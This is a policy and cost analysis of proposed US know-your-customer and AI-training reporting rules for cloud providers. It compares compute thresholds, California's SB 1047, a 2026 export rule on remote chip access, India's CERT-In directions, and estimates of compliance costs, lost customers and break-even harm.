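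BIS could create a tier for small firms that keeps the same identity checks but cuts the paperwork, because most of these firms' burden is fixed and does not depend on how many customers they verify. If a host with fewer than 500 foreign accounts updated and certified its CIP every three years instead of every year, its average cost for this work would fall from $6,601 to about $2,200 a year.

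## Reporting training runs and checking only large customers

Besides checking identities, providers would have to report foreign customers who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Writing such a report takes little time, but finding out that one is due could take far more, depending on how big a training run has to be before it counts. A size threshold could also apply to the identity checks, so that providers would verify only customers who rent a lot of computing power.

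### Filing a report

BIS's cost estimate combines the AI training reports with the paperwork that foreign resellers send their American suppliers. The national totals for this combined task work out to $4,084 each for 25 percent of firms in the low case and $11,000 each for 75 percent in the high case. BIS used the same shares for providers with foreign resellers, so the estimate seems to leave out providers that have no foreign resellers but rent chips directly to foreign AI developers.

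Each report is short, and the customer knows most of what goes into it, so the provider would send a few questions and pass on the answers. If that took 20 minutes, the time BIS estimates for an identity check, each report would cost $39. Getting the answers might take several emails, but even a full day of a manager's time costs less than $1,000.

### Knowing that a report is due

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected that providers cannot monitor the programs on their servers, so they cannot tell when a customer is training a model. It added that hosting companies probably lack staff who could judge whether a model met the technical conditions for a report, which BIS had not yet set. The coalition argued that almost any model could aid some part of an attack, if only by generating phone numbers to dial, so without those conditions a provider would have to treat every foreign customer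 who works with AI as reportable.

The coalition is right about the missing threshold. Suppose one in ten of the 1.8 million new foreign accounts in BIS's high case involved AI, and providers spent ten hours of a manager's time and ten of a lawyer's on each to decide whether to report it. That would cost $2,750 per account and about $505 million a year. Providers wouldn't spend 20 hours on a student's homework project, but under an open-ended definition they have no clear point at which to stop looking.

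The claim that providers cannot know about training runs is less convincing for the largest ones. A customer who wants tens of thousands of chips usually negotiates a contract well in advance, and the provider's engineers have to connect the machines. A salesperson who has rented 20,000 AI chips to a foreign AI company for six months knows enough to trigger the reporting duty without seeing the customer's code.

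The coalition asked BIS to let providers rely on self-certification, in which customers state whether their model meets the technical conditions. This would cost providers almost nothing, since they would only add a question to their sign-up forms and a clause to their larger contracts. The customer is also the only party that knows what the model is for. But a developer with something to hide would answer no, so the government would not learn about its model.

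In its comments, the coalition also cites a precedent that partly solves this problem. Federal rules on television captions let distributors rely on a programmer's certification unless they know, or should know, that it is false. A similar rule for AI training would let a provider accept a customer's "no" unless the provider's own records made it implausible.

### A training run of 10^26 operations

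Whether a provider's records can expose a false answer depends on the size of the run. Executive Order 14110 set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication.

Nvidia's H100, a widely rented AI chip from 2022, can perform about 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a well-run project might reach 40 percent of that speed. The time needed is then:

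*10^26 operations ÷ (989 trillion × 0.4 operations per second) ÷ 3,600 seconds per hour = about 70 million H100-hours*

At $2 per chip per hour, the run costs about $140 million. A customer with 10,000 H100s would need almost ten months to finish it, and one with 100,000 would need about a month.

A real training run suggests that this is slightly too low. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and the company's fact sheet for the model gives 30.8 million H100-hours. Scaled up to 10^26 operations, that comes to about 81 million hours, or $162 million. The result is more sensitive to the arithmetic and the rental price:

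| Change to the example | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 70 million | $140 million |
| Chips reach 30 percent of peak speed | 94 million | $187 million |
| Chips reach 50 percent of peak speed | 56 million | $112 million |
| 8-bit arithmetic, at twice the speed | 35 million | $70 million |
| Price of $3 an hour | 70 million | $211 million |

Few customers spend this much on one model. In September 2024, BIS proposed a separate reporting rule for AI developers, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters*. It estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the rule's thresholds, including one of 10^26 operations. The number has probably grown as chips have become faster. But the proposal concerned companies in the United States, many of which would not count as foreign customers, and some large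 developers use their own data centers instead of renting. A few dozen foreign customers a year seems a generous guess.

The cloud proposal's threshold could turn out much lower. At 10^24 operations, a run costs about $1.4 million on the same assumptions, and a well-funded startup could pay for several. At 10^23, a run costs $140,000, which a university laboratory could afford. Each reduction would add customers whom providers know less well and whose plans they are less likely to have discussed before signing a contract.

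### What billing and usage data reveal

Cloud companies charge by the type of machine and how long a customer uses it, so they have to record both. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) argue that providers can use such records to estimate how much computing a customer has done, and often what kind, without reading the customer's data or code.

The amount of computation is easier to check. A customer can have run at most the number of chips multiplied by their top speed and the rental time. Even at the H100's full 8-bit speed, which no real project sustains, 10^26 operations take 14 million H100-hours. A provider can therefore rule out any customer who has rented fewer, which at $2 an hour means anyone whose rentals total less than about $28 million. That excludes nearly everyone, including every customer of most small hosts. If a host rented 500 H100s to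 one customer for three years, the customer would still not reach 10^26 operations.

Above the ceiling, the provider has to distinguish training from other heavy uses, such as answering a model's users or simulating the weather. Heim and colleagues suggest using measurements providers can take from outside the program, such as network traffic and power use. In a typical training run, thousands of chips work in step and exchange results at regular intervals. A service that answers users' questions splits the work among small groups of chips, and its load rises and falls with the time of day.

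These patterns are less reliable than the bill. Developers now train many models by having them generate large numbers of answers and rewarding the good ones, and the generating stage looks much like ordinary use. A customer who wanted to avoid a report could also add unnecessary traffic, or divide the run among several providers so that each saw only part of it and might have no reason to ask questions. Dividing a run is difficult because the chips have to exchange results quickly, but it gets easier as the threshold falls.

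For most purposes, though, a provider can ask the few customers above the ceiling what they are doing and compare their answers with the measurements, instead of classifying workloads automatically. Suppose 30 providers are large enough to host a run of 10^26 operations, and each spends 100 hours of staff time building a monthly search of its billing records. At BIS's managerial wage, that costs a one-time total of $354,000. If the searches flag 60 foreign customers a year and each takes the 20 hours of review assumed above, the yearly cost is $165,000, about 1 percent of the $15.2 million in BIS's high estimate for processing reports. All of these inputs are guesses, but the yearly cost would stay below $2 million even with ten times as many flagged customers.

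### Verifying only large customers

If a high threshold keeps reporting cheap, it should do the same for identity checks. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require checks only on customers who buy enough computing power to develop the most advanced models. Providers would verify these customers, keep records and report high-risk ones. The government would adjust the threshold over time to keep up with the technology without burdening developers of smaller models. Egan and Heim also pointed out that a provider can suspend a rental at any moment, whereas a government cannot easily recall a chip after it is sold.

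California's legislature passed a version of this idea in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 mainly regulated AI developers, but it also covered companies that operate a "computing cluster," meaning a group of closely connected machines able to perform at least 10^20 operations a second. That takes about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, or half as many in 8-bit. When a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to do the following:

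- obtain the customer's identity, business purpose, means of payment, email address and telephone number
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- repeat both steps before each further use on that scale
- log the IP addresses from which the customer gained access, and keep records of its checks for seven years
- be able to shut down all the machines under the customer's control promptly.

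In some respects, the California duties would have cost less per customer than the federal ones. The bill applied to Americans and foreigners alike, so operators would not have had to determine which customers were foreign. It also did not require them to trace beneficial owners, and it let them accept a company's business contact details instead of an individual's. The shutdown requirement could have cost more than all the checks combined if an operator had to redesign its systems, but operators can already cut off customers who don't pay.

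The bill initially defined a covered model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train at market prices. The cost condition would have excluded more models as prices fell. At $1.40 an hour, the 70-million-hour run costs $98 million and would not be covered. The definition of a cluster also left a gap, because a customer could reach 10^26 operations in ten months on 10,000 H100s, which is far too few to count as a cluster. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

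Checking only customers above a threshold greatly reduces the number of checks. The table compares BIS's high case with two thresholds, using assumed numbers of customers and the costs per company from the earlier examples. The cost per check rises with the threshold because larger customers tend to have more complicated ownership.

| Who needs a check | Checks a year | Cost per check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
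| Every new foreign customer (BIS high case) | 1,837,000 | $39 | $71.5 million |
| Foreign customers able to train a model with 10^24 operations | 2,000 | $161 | $322,000 |
| Foreign customers able to train a model with 10^26 operations | 50 | $4,500 | $225,000 |

At the lower threshold, the number of checks falls by 99.9 percent. Even if ten times as many customers had to be checked as the table assumes, the total would be only $3.2 million. Fixed costs also fall, because a host without enough chips to reach the threshold would not need a customer identification program, identity-checking software or yearly certification.

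The provider still has to notice when a customer approaches the threshold. Someone could open 50 accounts under different names and keep each just below it, and a provider that had verified none of them might not see the connection. This risk is small for very large runs, because chips rented through separate accounts do not normally share the fast network that training needs. The risk would be serious if the threshold were a few hundred chip-hours, and the provider would have to identify small customers to find out which accounts belonged to the same person.

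Such a threshold would also remove nearly all of the rule's effect on ordinary cybercrime. A hacker who sends fraudulent emails or controls hijacked computers can work from a server that has no AI chip and rents for $5 a month. That is $60 a year, while a training run of 10^24 operations costs $1.4 million. A threshold of $100 a month would not help, since the hacker could rent several servers and stay below it. Most attacks that use AI would also fall below the training threshold, because running an existing model takes far less computing power than training one. Eight H100s, for example, rent for $16 an hour at the price used here.

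A rule limited to large customers would therefore not achieve the purpose of Executive Order 13984, though it could work as a cheap rule about AI development. When BSA asked BIS to concentrate on the most capable models, it was in effect asking for a rule with a different purpose.

### The November 2026 export rule

BIS has since adopted a binding rule with a computing threshold. US export controls already required a license to send advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips in data centers elsewhere. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that the export regulations did not cover providing computing power over the internet, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The new rule partly reverses that position. It aims to bring controls on remote access closer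 to those on physical shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed work on the rule and wrote the text.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to get a license to export or re-export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows that they will go into a data center that supplies a "significant" volume of computing power to certain customers. These customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, puts the number of embargoed countries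 at more than 20, including China, Iran and North Korea. The requirement applies wherever the data center is, although Johnson describes it as applying to data centers in the embargoed countries.

BIS reviews applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it considers them less of a threat.

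The rule makes three other changes:

- Sellers need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller files certain reports.
- Chip factories and packaging companies have fewer ways to show that a customer's advanced chip does not need a license.
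- BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 that it had never enforced.

### Converting the threshold into chips

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in US export controls. A chip's TPP is its top speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so 759 H100s exceed the threshold. So do 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, at about 36,000 each, or roughly 2,400 of the older A100s, at about 5,000 each.

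Renting 759 H100s for a year costs about $13.3 million at $2 an hour each. At 40 percent of top speed, they would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations, roughly a tenth of the 10^26 threshold in Executive Order 14110. The export threshold therefore covers many more customers than the order's threshold would, but it is still far above anything a small business or an ordinary hacker rents. It also measures capacity instead of the size of a training run, so a data center operator can apply it by counting chips, without knowing what they are used for. This avoids most of the problem with detecting AI training.

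The recommender exemption brings part of that problem back. If a Chinese online shop rents 1,000 H100s to recommend products, the operator needs some evidence that the shop is not also training a language model on them. Usage patterns could help, but the operator would probably start with the customer's own statement, as the coalition suggested for training reports.

Chips at different sites can also count together toward the threshold. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers," which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. An operator that rents a Chinese company 400 H100s in Norway and another 400 in Japan is below the threshold at each site but above it if the sites are linked. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve such customers from the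 rest. This would simplify compliance but could leave chips idle at one site while customers wait at another.

The rule's effect also depends on whether different customers' chips are counted together. BIS refers to "companies" in the rule's summary and to "an entity" in its background section. Ten unrelated Chinese firms each renting 100 H100s from one data center would exceed the threshold of 759 only if their chips were counted together. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and how capacity is added up among the main points on which industry should consider commenting.

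### Tracing the parent company

The export rule requires the name and headquarters of the company at the top of a customer's ownership chain, rather than the customer's beneficial owners. Suppose a software firm in Dublin belongs to a Cayman Islands holding company with its head office in Hangzhou, China. Neither company is registered in China, but the rule applies because the ultimate parent has its headquarters there.

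Identifying a customer's parent company should usually be easier than finding individual owners, since large groups tend to publish their structure. But BIS also requires data centers and chip exporters to conduct "robust due diligence" on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. Read literally, this requirement covers a Chinese fund with 3 percent of the shares, although that stake alone would not make a license necessary.

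The cost is small for a business of this kind. Suppose a Norwegian operator has 5,000 H100s and 40 corporate customers. If tracing one customer's parent company takes ten hours of a manager's time and five of a lawyer's, it would cost $1,965 at the wage rates BIS uses. Tracing all 40 would cost $78,600, while the chips would bring in up to $88 million a year. If the threshold of 759 H100s applied to each customer separately, at most six customers could exceed it, and tracing them would cost less than $12,000. Even if the threshold applied to all customers combined, the operator could start with the largest and stop once the remaining customers together rented fewer than 759 H100s.

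The operator would also have to keep its information current. If it starts supplying significant computing power to a covered company after buying the chips, then the operator, the owner or whoever makes the transfer needs a license. An existing customer could also become covered if a Chinese group bought it. Chip sellers have a similar duty, because the license depends on what they know about the data center's customers at the time of the sale. A server manufacturer may therefore ask the Norwegian operator which customers rent its machines. The rule also covers chips built into foreign-made equipment, because the usual exemption for products with little American content does not apply.

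### The deadline and the cost of a license

Data centers that were already supplying significant computing power to covered companies before November 19, 2026 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. An operator that continues without one may "face future export restrictions." Applying by the deadline is not enough. BIS's general regulations allow it up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, so an operator that spent a month tracing customers and preparing its application could miss the deadline even if BIS met its own time limit.

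Filling in the form is a very small part of the cost. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), a separate rule from the same month, estimates that the agency's standard license application takes 29.7 minutes, which is about $58 of work at the managerial wage in the cloud proposal. That estimate is for the general application form and does not measure the work of tracing parent companies or watching for new customers. If a lawyer spent 100 hours on the evidence and on questions from officials, one application would cost $15,700. That is still little compared with $13.3 million a year in rent, so most of what an operator stands to lose is the contract.

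Operators may also need advice about past business. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS made "significant but contestable" statements in the rule about whether earlier arrangements that gave such customers remote access were legal. An operator that had relied on BIS's advice from 2009 and 2014 would want to know whether it now risks a penalty for those arrangements.

Industry could not challenge the costs in advance because, as Johnson reports, the Commerce Department issued the 132-page rule under a 2018 export control law without the usual notice and comment. Companies have until January 19, 2027, two months after the rule took effect, to respond. Morrison Foerster expects major effects on many industries and suggests that data center operators, cloud companies and chip designers consider raising concerns with BIS directly or through trade groups.

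### Why it is not a general customer check

The November rule is an export-licensing rule. It does not require cloud companies to verify everyone who opens an account, run a customer identification program or certify their procedures every year. A provider that rents ordinary servers without advanced chips has no obligations under it, so its customers could remain anonymous, whether they are small foreign businesses or hackers renting $5 servers.

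The November rule's license requirement also appears not to cover chips that never leave the United States. It applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and renting out a machine in Virginia that its owner bought in California involves none of these. The 2024 proposal would cover that rental, but it excludes American companies' foreign subsidiaries, which the November rule can cover. If BIS finalized the proposal, a company with data centers in the United States and abroad could therefore face both sets of duties, with different definitions of who counts as foreign and different questions about ownership. It could save money by asking each large customer for both sets of information at once.

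Customer checks have nevertheless begun to appear in export rules. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register on chip exports to China includes a condition that the recipient use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. Because the condition applies to companies that receive advanced chips, it covers far fewer firms than the 2024 proposal. A bill in Congress would go further and apply export controls to some foreign use of computers in the United States. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, implementing the bill would probably require more customer checks. Their cost would depend largely on whether the final bill or its regulations set a threshold as high as 759 H100s.

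## Lost customers and diverted security work

Customer checks can also reduce a provider's sales. Some applicants leave when a website asks for a passport, and some honest applicants fail the check. Companies may prefer a foreign provider that does not ask who owns them. BIS did not estimate any of these losses, or the value of the security work that staff might drop to run the checks.

### Customers who give up or fail the check

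The Internet Infrastructure Coalition told BIS that law-abiding people have ordinary reasons to withhold their names and addresses, such as fear of data theft or a dislike of being watched. It expects some of them to go without cloud services, give false details or buy from a foreign provider, but it doesn't say how many.

Even a small share could matter, because a check costs a few dollars and a customer may pay for years. Take the earlier example of a host with 950 individual and 50 corporate customers abroad, whose checks cost $13,850. Suppose individuals pay $10 a month and companies pay $500, both stay for two years, and the host keeps 40 percent of its revenue as profit. An individual is then worth $96 in profit and a company $4,800. If the same share of both groups leaves at sign-up, the host loses the following:

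| Share of applicants who leave | Lost revenue | Lost profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $16,560 | $6,624 |
| 5% | $41,400 | $16,560 |
| 10% | $82,800 | $33,120 |
| 20% | $165,600 | $66,240 |

Once about 4 percent of applicants leave, the host loses more profit than it spends on the checks. Most of the loss comes from companies. Losing two of the 50 companies would cost the host more than checking all of them.

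The result is different for very cheap servers. If the individuals paid $5 a month and stayed for one year, each would bring in $24 of profit, and a quarter of them would have to leave for the lost profit to match the $5,800 cost of checking individuals. Some of those who left would be criminals, whom the rule is meant to keep out.

Wrongful rejections add to the loss. Reviewing the 100 individuals whom the software rejects in the example costs $3,900 and, if all of them are honest, saves up to $9,600 in profit. If the customers were worth only $24 each, the reviews would cost more than they save, and the host would do better to turn those people away. With the worst product in GSA's test, which rejected more than half of genuine users, a host that did no reviews would lose about $48,000 in profit.

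### Foreign competitors

The proposed rule would apply to American providers but not to their foreign rivals. A hosting company in Frankfurt could sign up the Lisbon design studio without asking who owns it. According to the Department of Commerce, some commenters in 2021 also warned that foreign customers would switch to foreign providers if the Secretary could restrict their American accounts.

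The coalition argues that foreign rivals could charge less because they would not have to rebuild their sign-up systems. The price difference looks small for most customers. In the example, the checks cost 1.7 percent of the $828,000 that the 1,000 customers pay over two years, although set-up costs could add much more for a small host. The questions are probably a bigger deterrent than the price, especially for companies that consider their ownership confidential.

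Several people who briefed NSTAC for its 2023 report also expected a political reaction, because Europeans might see the checks as a new American surveillance program directed at them. European officials had already objected to the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that confirmed American providers must produce data under a valid legal order even when they store it abroad. In emerging markets where Chinese data collection is less of a concern, Chinese providers such as Alibaba and Huawei could gain the most.

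Large American companies could avoid part of this problem because the proposal excludes their foreign subsidiaries. An Irish subsidiary that owned a data center in Dublin could serve the Lisbon studio from there without a CIP, an option that a Texas host with no foreign subsidiary wouldn't have. But a subsidiary that sold space on its parent's American servers would probably count as a foreign reseller and need a CIP.

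There is little evidence on how many customers would switch. One briefer told NSTAC that another government's customer checks had significantly hurt business in that country because customers did not want to give the extra information. NSTAC does not name the company or the country, and gives no figures. Existing customers would have to move their software and data to a new provider, so new customers seem more likely than existing ones to go elsewhere.

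The disadvantage would shrink if other countries adopted similar rules. One briefer said that foreign bank customers have not complained about American identity checks because banks elsewhere have to run them too. NSTAC said that no comparable regime for internet companies existed outside the United States, although India had adopted one the year before.

### India's rules for cloud and VPN companies

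CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) apply to data centers and to providers of cloud services, virtual private servers and VPNs. CERT-In is the Indian government's computer emergency response team. These companies must record:

- the customer's validated name, address and contact numbers
- the customer's "ownership pattern" and purpose for hiring the service
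- the dates of hire and the IP addresses the customer used
- the email address, IP address and time of registration.

Providers must keep this information for at least five years after the customer leaves, compared with two in the American proposal. The Indian rules also cover domestic customers, so providers do not have to work out who is foreign. The same directions require companies to report cyber incidents within six hours and keep 180 days of system logs in India, so the cost of the customer checks is hard to isolate.

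CERT-In issued the directions on April 28, 2022, and gave companies 60 days to comply. On June 27, its *Extension of timelines for enforcement of Cyber Security Directions of 28th April* (2022) postponed the validation of names, addresses and contact numbers until September 25, and gave small and medium-sized firms until then to comply with all the directions.

Several VPN companies withdrew their servers from India instead of complying. ExpressVPN announced its withdrawal on June 2, according to The Record's *ExpressVPN pulls servers out of India over cybersecurity law*. TechRadar reported that Surfshark followed within days, and MakeUseOf reported that NordVPN had confirmed it would do the same. ExpressVPN objected that companies would have to store users' real names, IP addresses and usage patterns. The list of required customer details does not include usage patterns, though the separate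 duty to keep system logs might cover them.

These companies kept their customers after the withdrawals. ExpressVPN continued to offer Indian IP addresses from servers in Singapore and the United Kingdom, and Proton VPN's *We replaced VPN servers in India to keep your data private* describes a similar arrangement in Singapore. The episode therefore shows that suppliers will leave a country, but not that customers will change suppliers.

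It is also a poor guide to business cloud services. Consumer VPNs sell privacy, and a record of who used which IP address defeats much of the purpose of buying one. A company that rents a database server usually gives its provider a name and a billing address anyway. CERT-In was itself expected to treat business users differently. Barik, in *CERT-In’s new cybersecurity norms*, reported that the agency might limit the VPN requirements to services for the general public and leave out corporate VPNs. Consumer VPNs remained legal in July 2026, but the 2022 directions still affected them, as did a 2026 order on blocking gambling sites, according to Vatsa (2026), in *Will VPNs Be Banned In India?*

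Amazon Web Services (AWS) stayed in India and built the checks into its sign-up process. According to AWS's *Manage accounts in India*, customers with an Indian contact or billing address must pass verification to get or keep access. Individuals can use a tax card, voter card or driving license, and companies can use a tax card or certificate of incorporation. The name on the account must exactly match the one on the document.

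These requirements can exclude honest customers. On AWS's question-and-answer site, re:Post, one would-be customer reported being unable to complete verification because they had only an Aadhaar card, India's most widely held form of identification. This is a single case. The Indian provider E2E Networks accepts Aadhaar, so a customer whom AWS turned away could go there.

E2E's own process seems to have become easier. According to an older guide, E2E Networks' *International Customer Validation Process FAQs*, E2E asked individuals for a copy of an identity document and proof of address, such as a recent utility bill. Under its *Complete customer validation (KYC)*, a foreign customer now photographs an identity document and takes a selfie in a window run by Stripe, and no longer needs proof of address. One person can validate an entire company's account, and an Indian company with a sales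 tax number can make a payment of any size instead.

E2E also tries to limit abandonment and wrongful rejection. Customers can look around their account before the check, retry as often as they need and, in India, switch to another method if one keeps failing. Eligible new customers receive free credits once they pass. These credits are a cost of the checks if E2E would not have given them otherwise.

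AWS and E2E show that cloud companies can run identity checks and stay in a large market, and that the checks can become fairly simple. Their instructions do not show how many customers gave up. India is also a weak test of competitiveness, because its rules apply to both Indian and foreign-owned data centers in the country. A customer who disliked the checks at AWS would meet similar ones at E2E or at NeevCloud, whose *Customer Validation Process for Indian Customers* cites the same directions. Under the American proposal, that customer could choose a foreign provider that is not required to run the checks.

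India's experience also provides little evidence about the most expensive part of the American proposal, tracing the individuals behind a company. AWS asks companies for their type of ownership and the name of one senior manager, and E2E asks for no company documents. Both seem to read "ownership pattern" as requiring much less than the names and identities of everyone with a 25 percent stake.

### The advisory committee's finding

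The strongest official support for critics of the proposal came from NSTAC. In December 2022, the White House asked the committee to study how foreign attackers abuse American internet infrastructure. A subcommittee spent several months hearing from companies, researchers and government agencies, including the FBI and BIS. It concluded that making providers verify foreign customers would be unlikely to reduce the abuse and could cause friction with US allies. The full committee unanimously approved the subcommittee's report on September 26, 2023, according to NSTAC's *Member Conference Call* (2023).

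Briefers argued that the attackers who most worry investigators, such as those working for foreign governments, are also the best at evading identity checks. These attackers can pose as Americans, break into a legitimate customer's account or move to an uncooperative host abroad. A rule aimed at foreigners would give them more reason to pose as Americans. Demand for stolen identities could also grow, harming the people they are stolen from.

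Many of the companies that reached this conclusion would have to follow the rule. Microsoft's Scott Charney chaired the committee, and executives from Amazon and the chip and software company Broadcom led the subcommittee. Google, Microsoft and Oracle also had staff on the subcommittee, so all four companies that NSTAC gives as examples of large hosting providers took part. Two officials from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, were also members. The White House had asked for ideas that would keep the existing voluntary model, which put a mandatory rule at a disadvantage.

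The committee may still be right, but its conclusion rests on expert opinion. NSTAC acknowledged that nobody had good documentation of how common the abuse was. Some government briefers thought standardized customer data would make it easier to monitor threats, but another said there was no data on whether the checks would be useful.

The finding is also narrower than critics suggest, because it concerns a requirement to collect national identification numbers along with other information, and BIS later left those numbers out. Hock Tan of Broadcom told the committee before the vote that customer checks alone were unlikely to reduce abuse. His statement leaves open whether they would help when combined with monitoring.

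### How identity records could help

Identity checks could be useful even if they don't stop every attacker. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes attackers who abandon rented servers before anyone can investigate. Some buy through foreign resellers that may not record their customers' identities, so investigators get little useful information even with a legal order. The Department of Commerce says this also makes it harder to identify victims and help them defend their networks.

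The records required by the proposed rule would give investigators more information. Even false details might help if the same ones appeared on several accounts. The checks would also raise costs for attackers, particularly those who go through many accounts, because each new account would need a believable identity. A government agency that needs only a few servers could easily afford this, so the rule would probably hinder ordinary criminals more than foreign spies.

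Moving abroad also has drawbacks for attackers. Some foreign hosts, known as "bulletproof" hosts, knowingly rent servers to criminals and ignore complaints. In guidance published by IC3, the FBI's internet crime reporting center, government agencies encourage networks to filter traffic from these hosts. The agencies think this could force criminals to use legitimate providers that respond to complaints and police requests, where identity records would be more useful. But identity checks could also push some criminals the other way, to hosts that networks have not yet blocked and American courts cannot easily reach.

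### Time taken from security work

The coalition argues that providers would have less time and money for detecting abuse, which it considers far more effective than collecting identities. In BIS's high case, a firm would need about 333 hours a year to check customers and 341 hours to update and certify its CIP, which together make up about a third of one employee's working year. A small host with two people working on abuse would lose about a sixth of their time if it gave them all of these tasks.

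The host could hire someone to do the compliance work instead of diverting security staff, and BIS's estimate already includes that person's wages. Counting both those wages and the lost security work would count the same hours twice. The diversion adds a cost only insofar as the security work was worth more than the wages.

The diverted security work could be worth considerably more while a provider sets up its checks. The engineers who understand the sign-up system would have to add the identity checks, and they may also maintain the fraud screening. A small host can't replace them quickly. If adding the checks took a year, as one coalition member estimated, improvements to fraud screening might have to wait that long.

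### The break-even point

At BIS's high estimate of its yearly cost, the rule would break even when

*yearly harm from the attacks it targets × share of that harm it prevents = $171.7 million*

BIS gave no figure for either factor, so the table uses illustrative amounts of harm:

| Yearly harm | Share the rule would have to prevent |
|---|---|
| $500 million | 34% |
| $1 billion | 17% |
| $10 billion | 1.7% |
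| $50 billion | 0.3% |

A rule that most attackers evaded could still pay for itself if the harm came to tens of billions of dollars, but if the harm were $500 million, the rule would have to work much better than NSTAC expected.

The same calculation is possible per attacker. Suppose one in 1,000 of the new foreign accounts in BIS's high case belongs to an attacker and the checks stop a tenth of these attackers, about 184 a year. The rule would break even if each of them would otherwise have caused about $935,000 of harm. If one account in 100 belonged to an attacker, the figure would fall to about $93,500. The theft of a company's trade secrets could easily cost more than either amount, but a server that sends spam for a week probably would not.

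Lost sales raise the break-even point. If each of the 1,837 firms in the high case lost $33,120 in profit, as the example host does when 10 percent of applicants leave, the total cost would rise by about $61 million, to $233 million. The rule also prevents no harm when attackers just move to another provider that lets them do the same damage. If half of the attackers whom the checks stopped did so from servers abroad, the rule would have to stop twice as many to break even.
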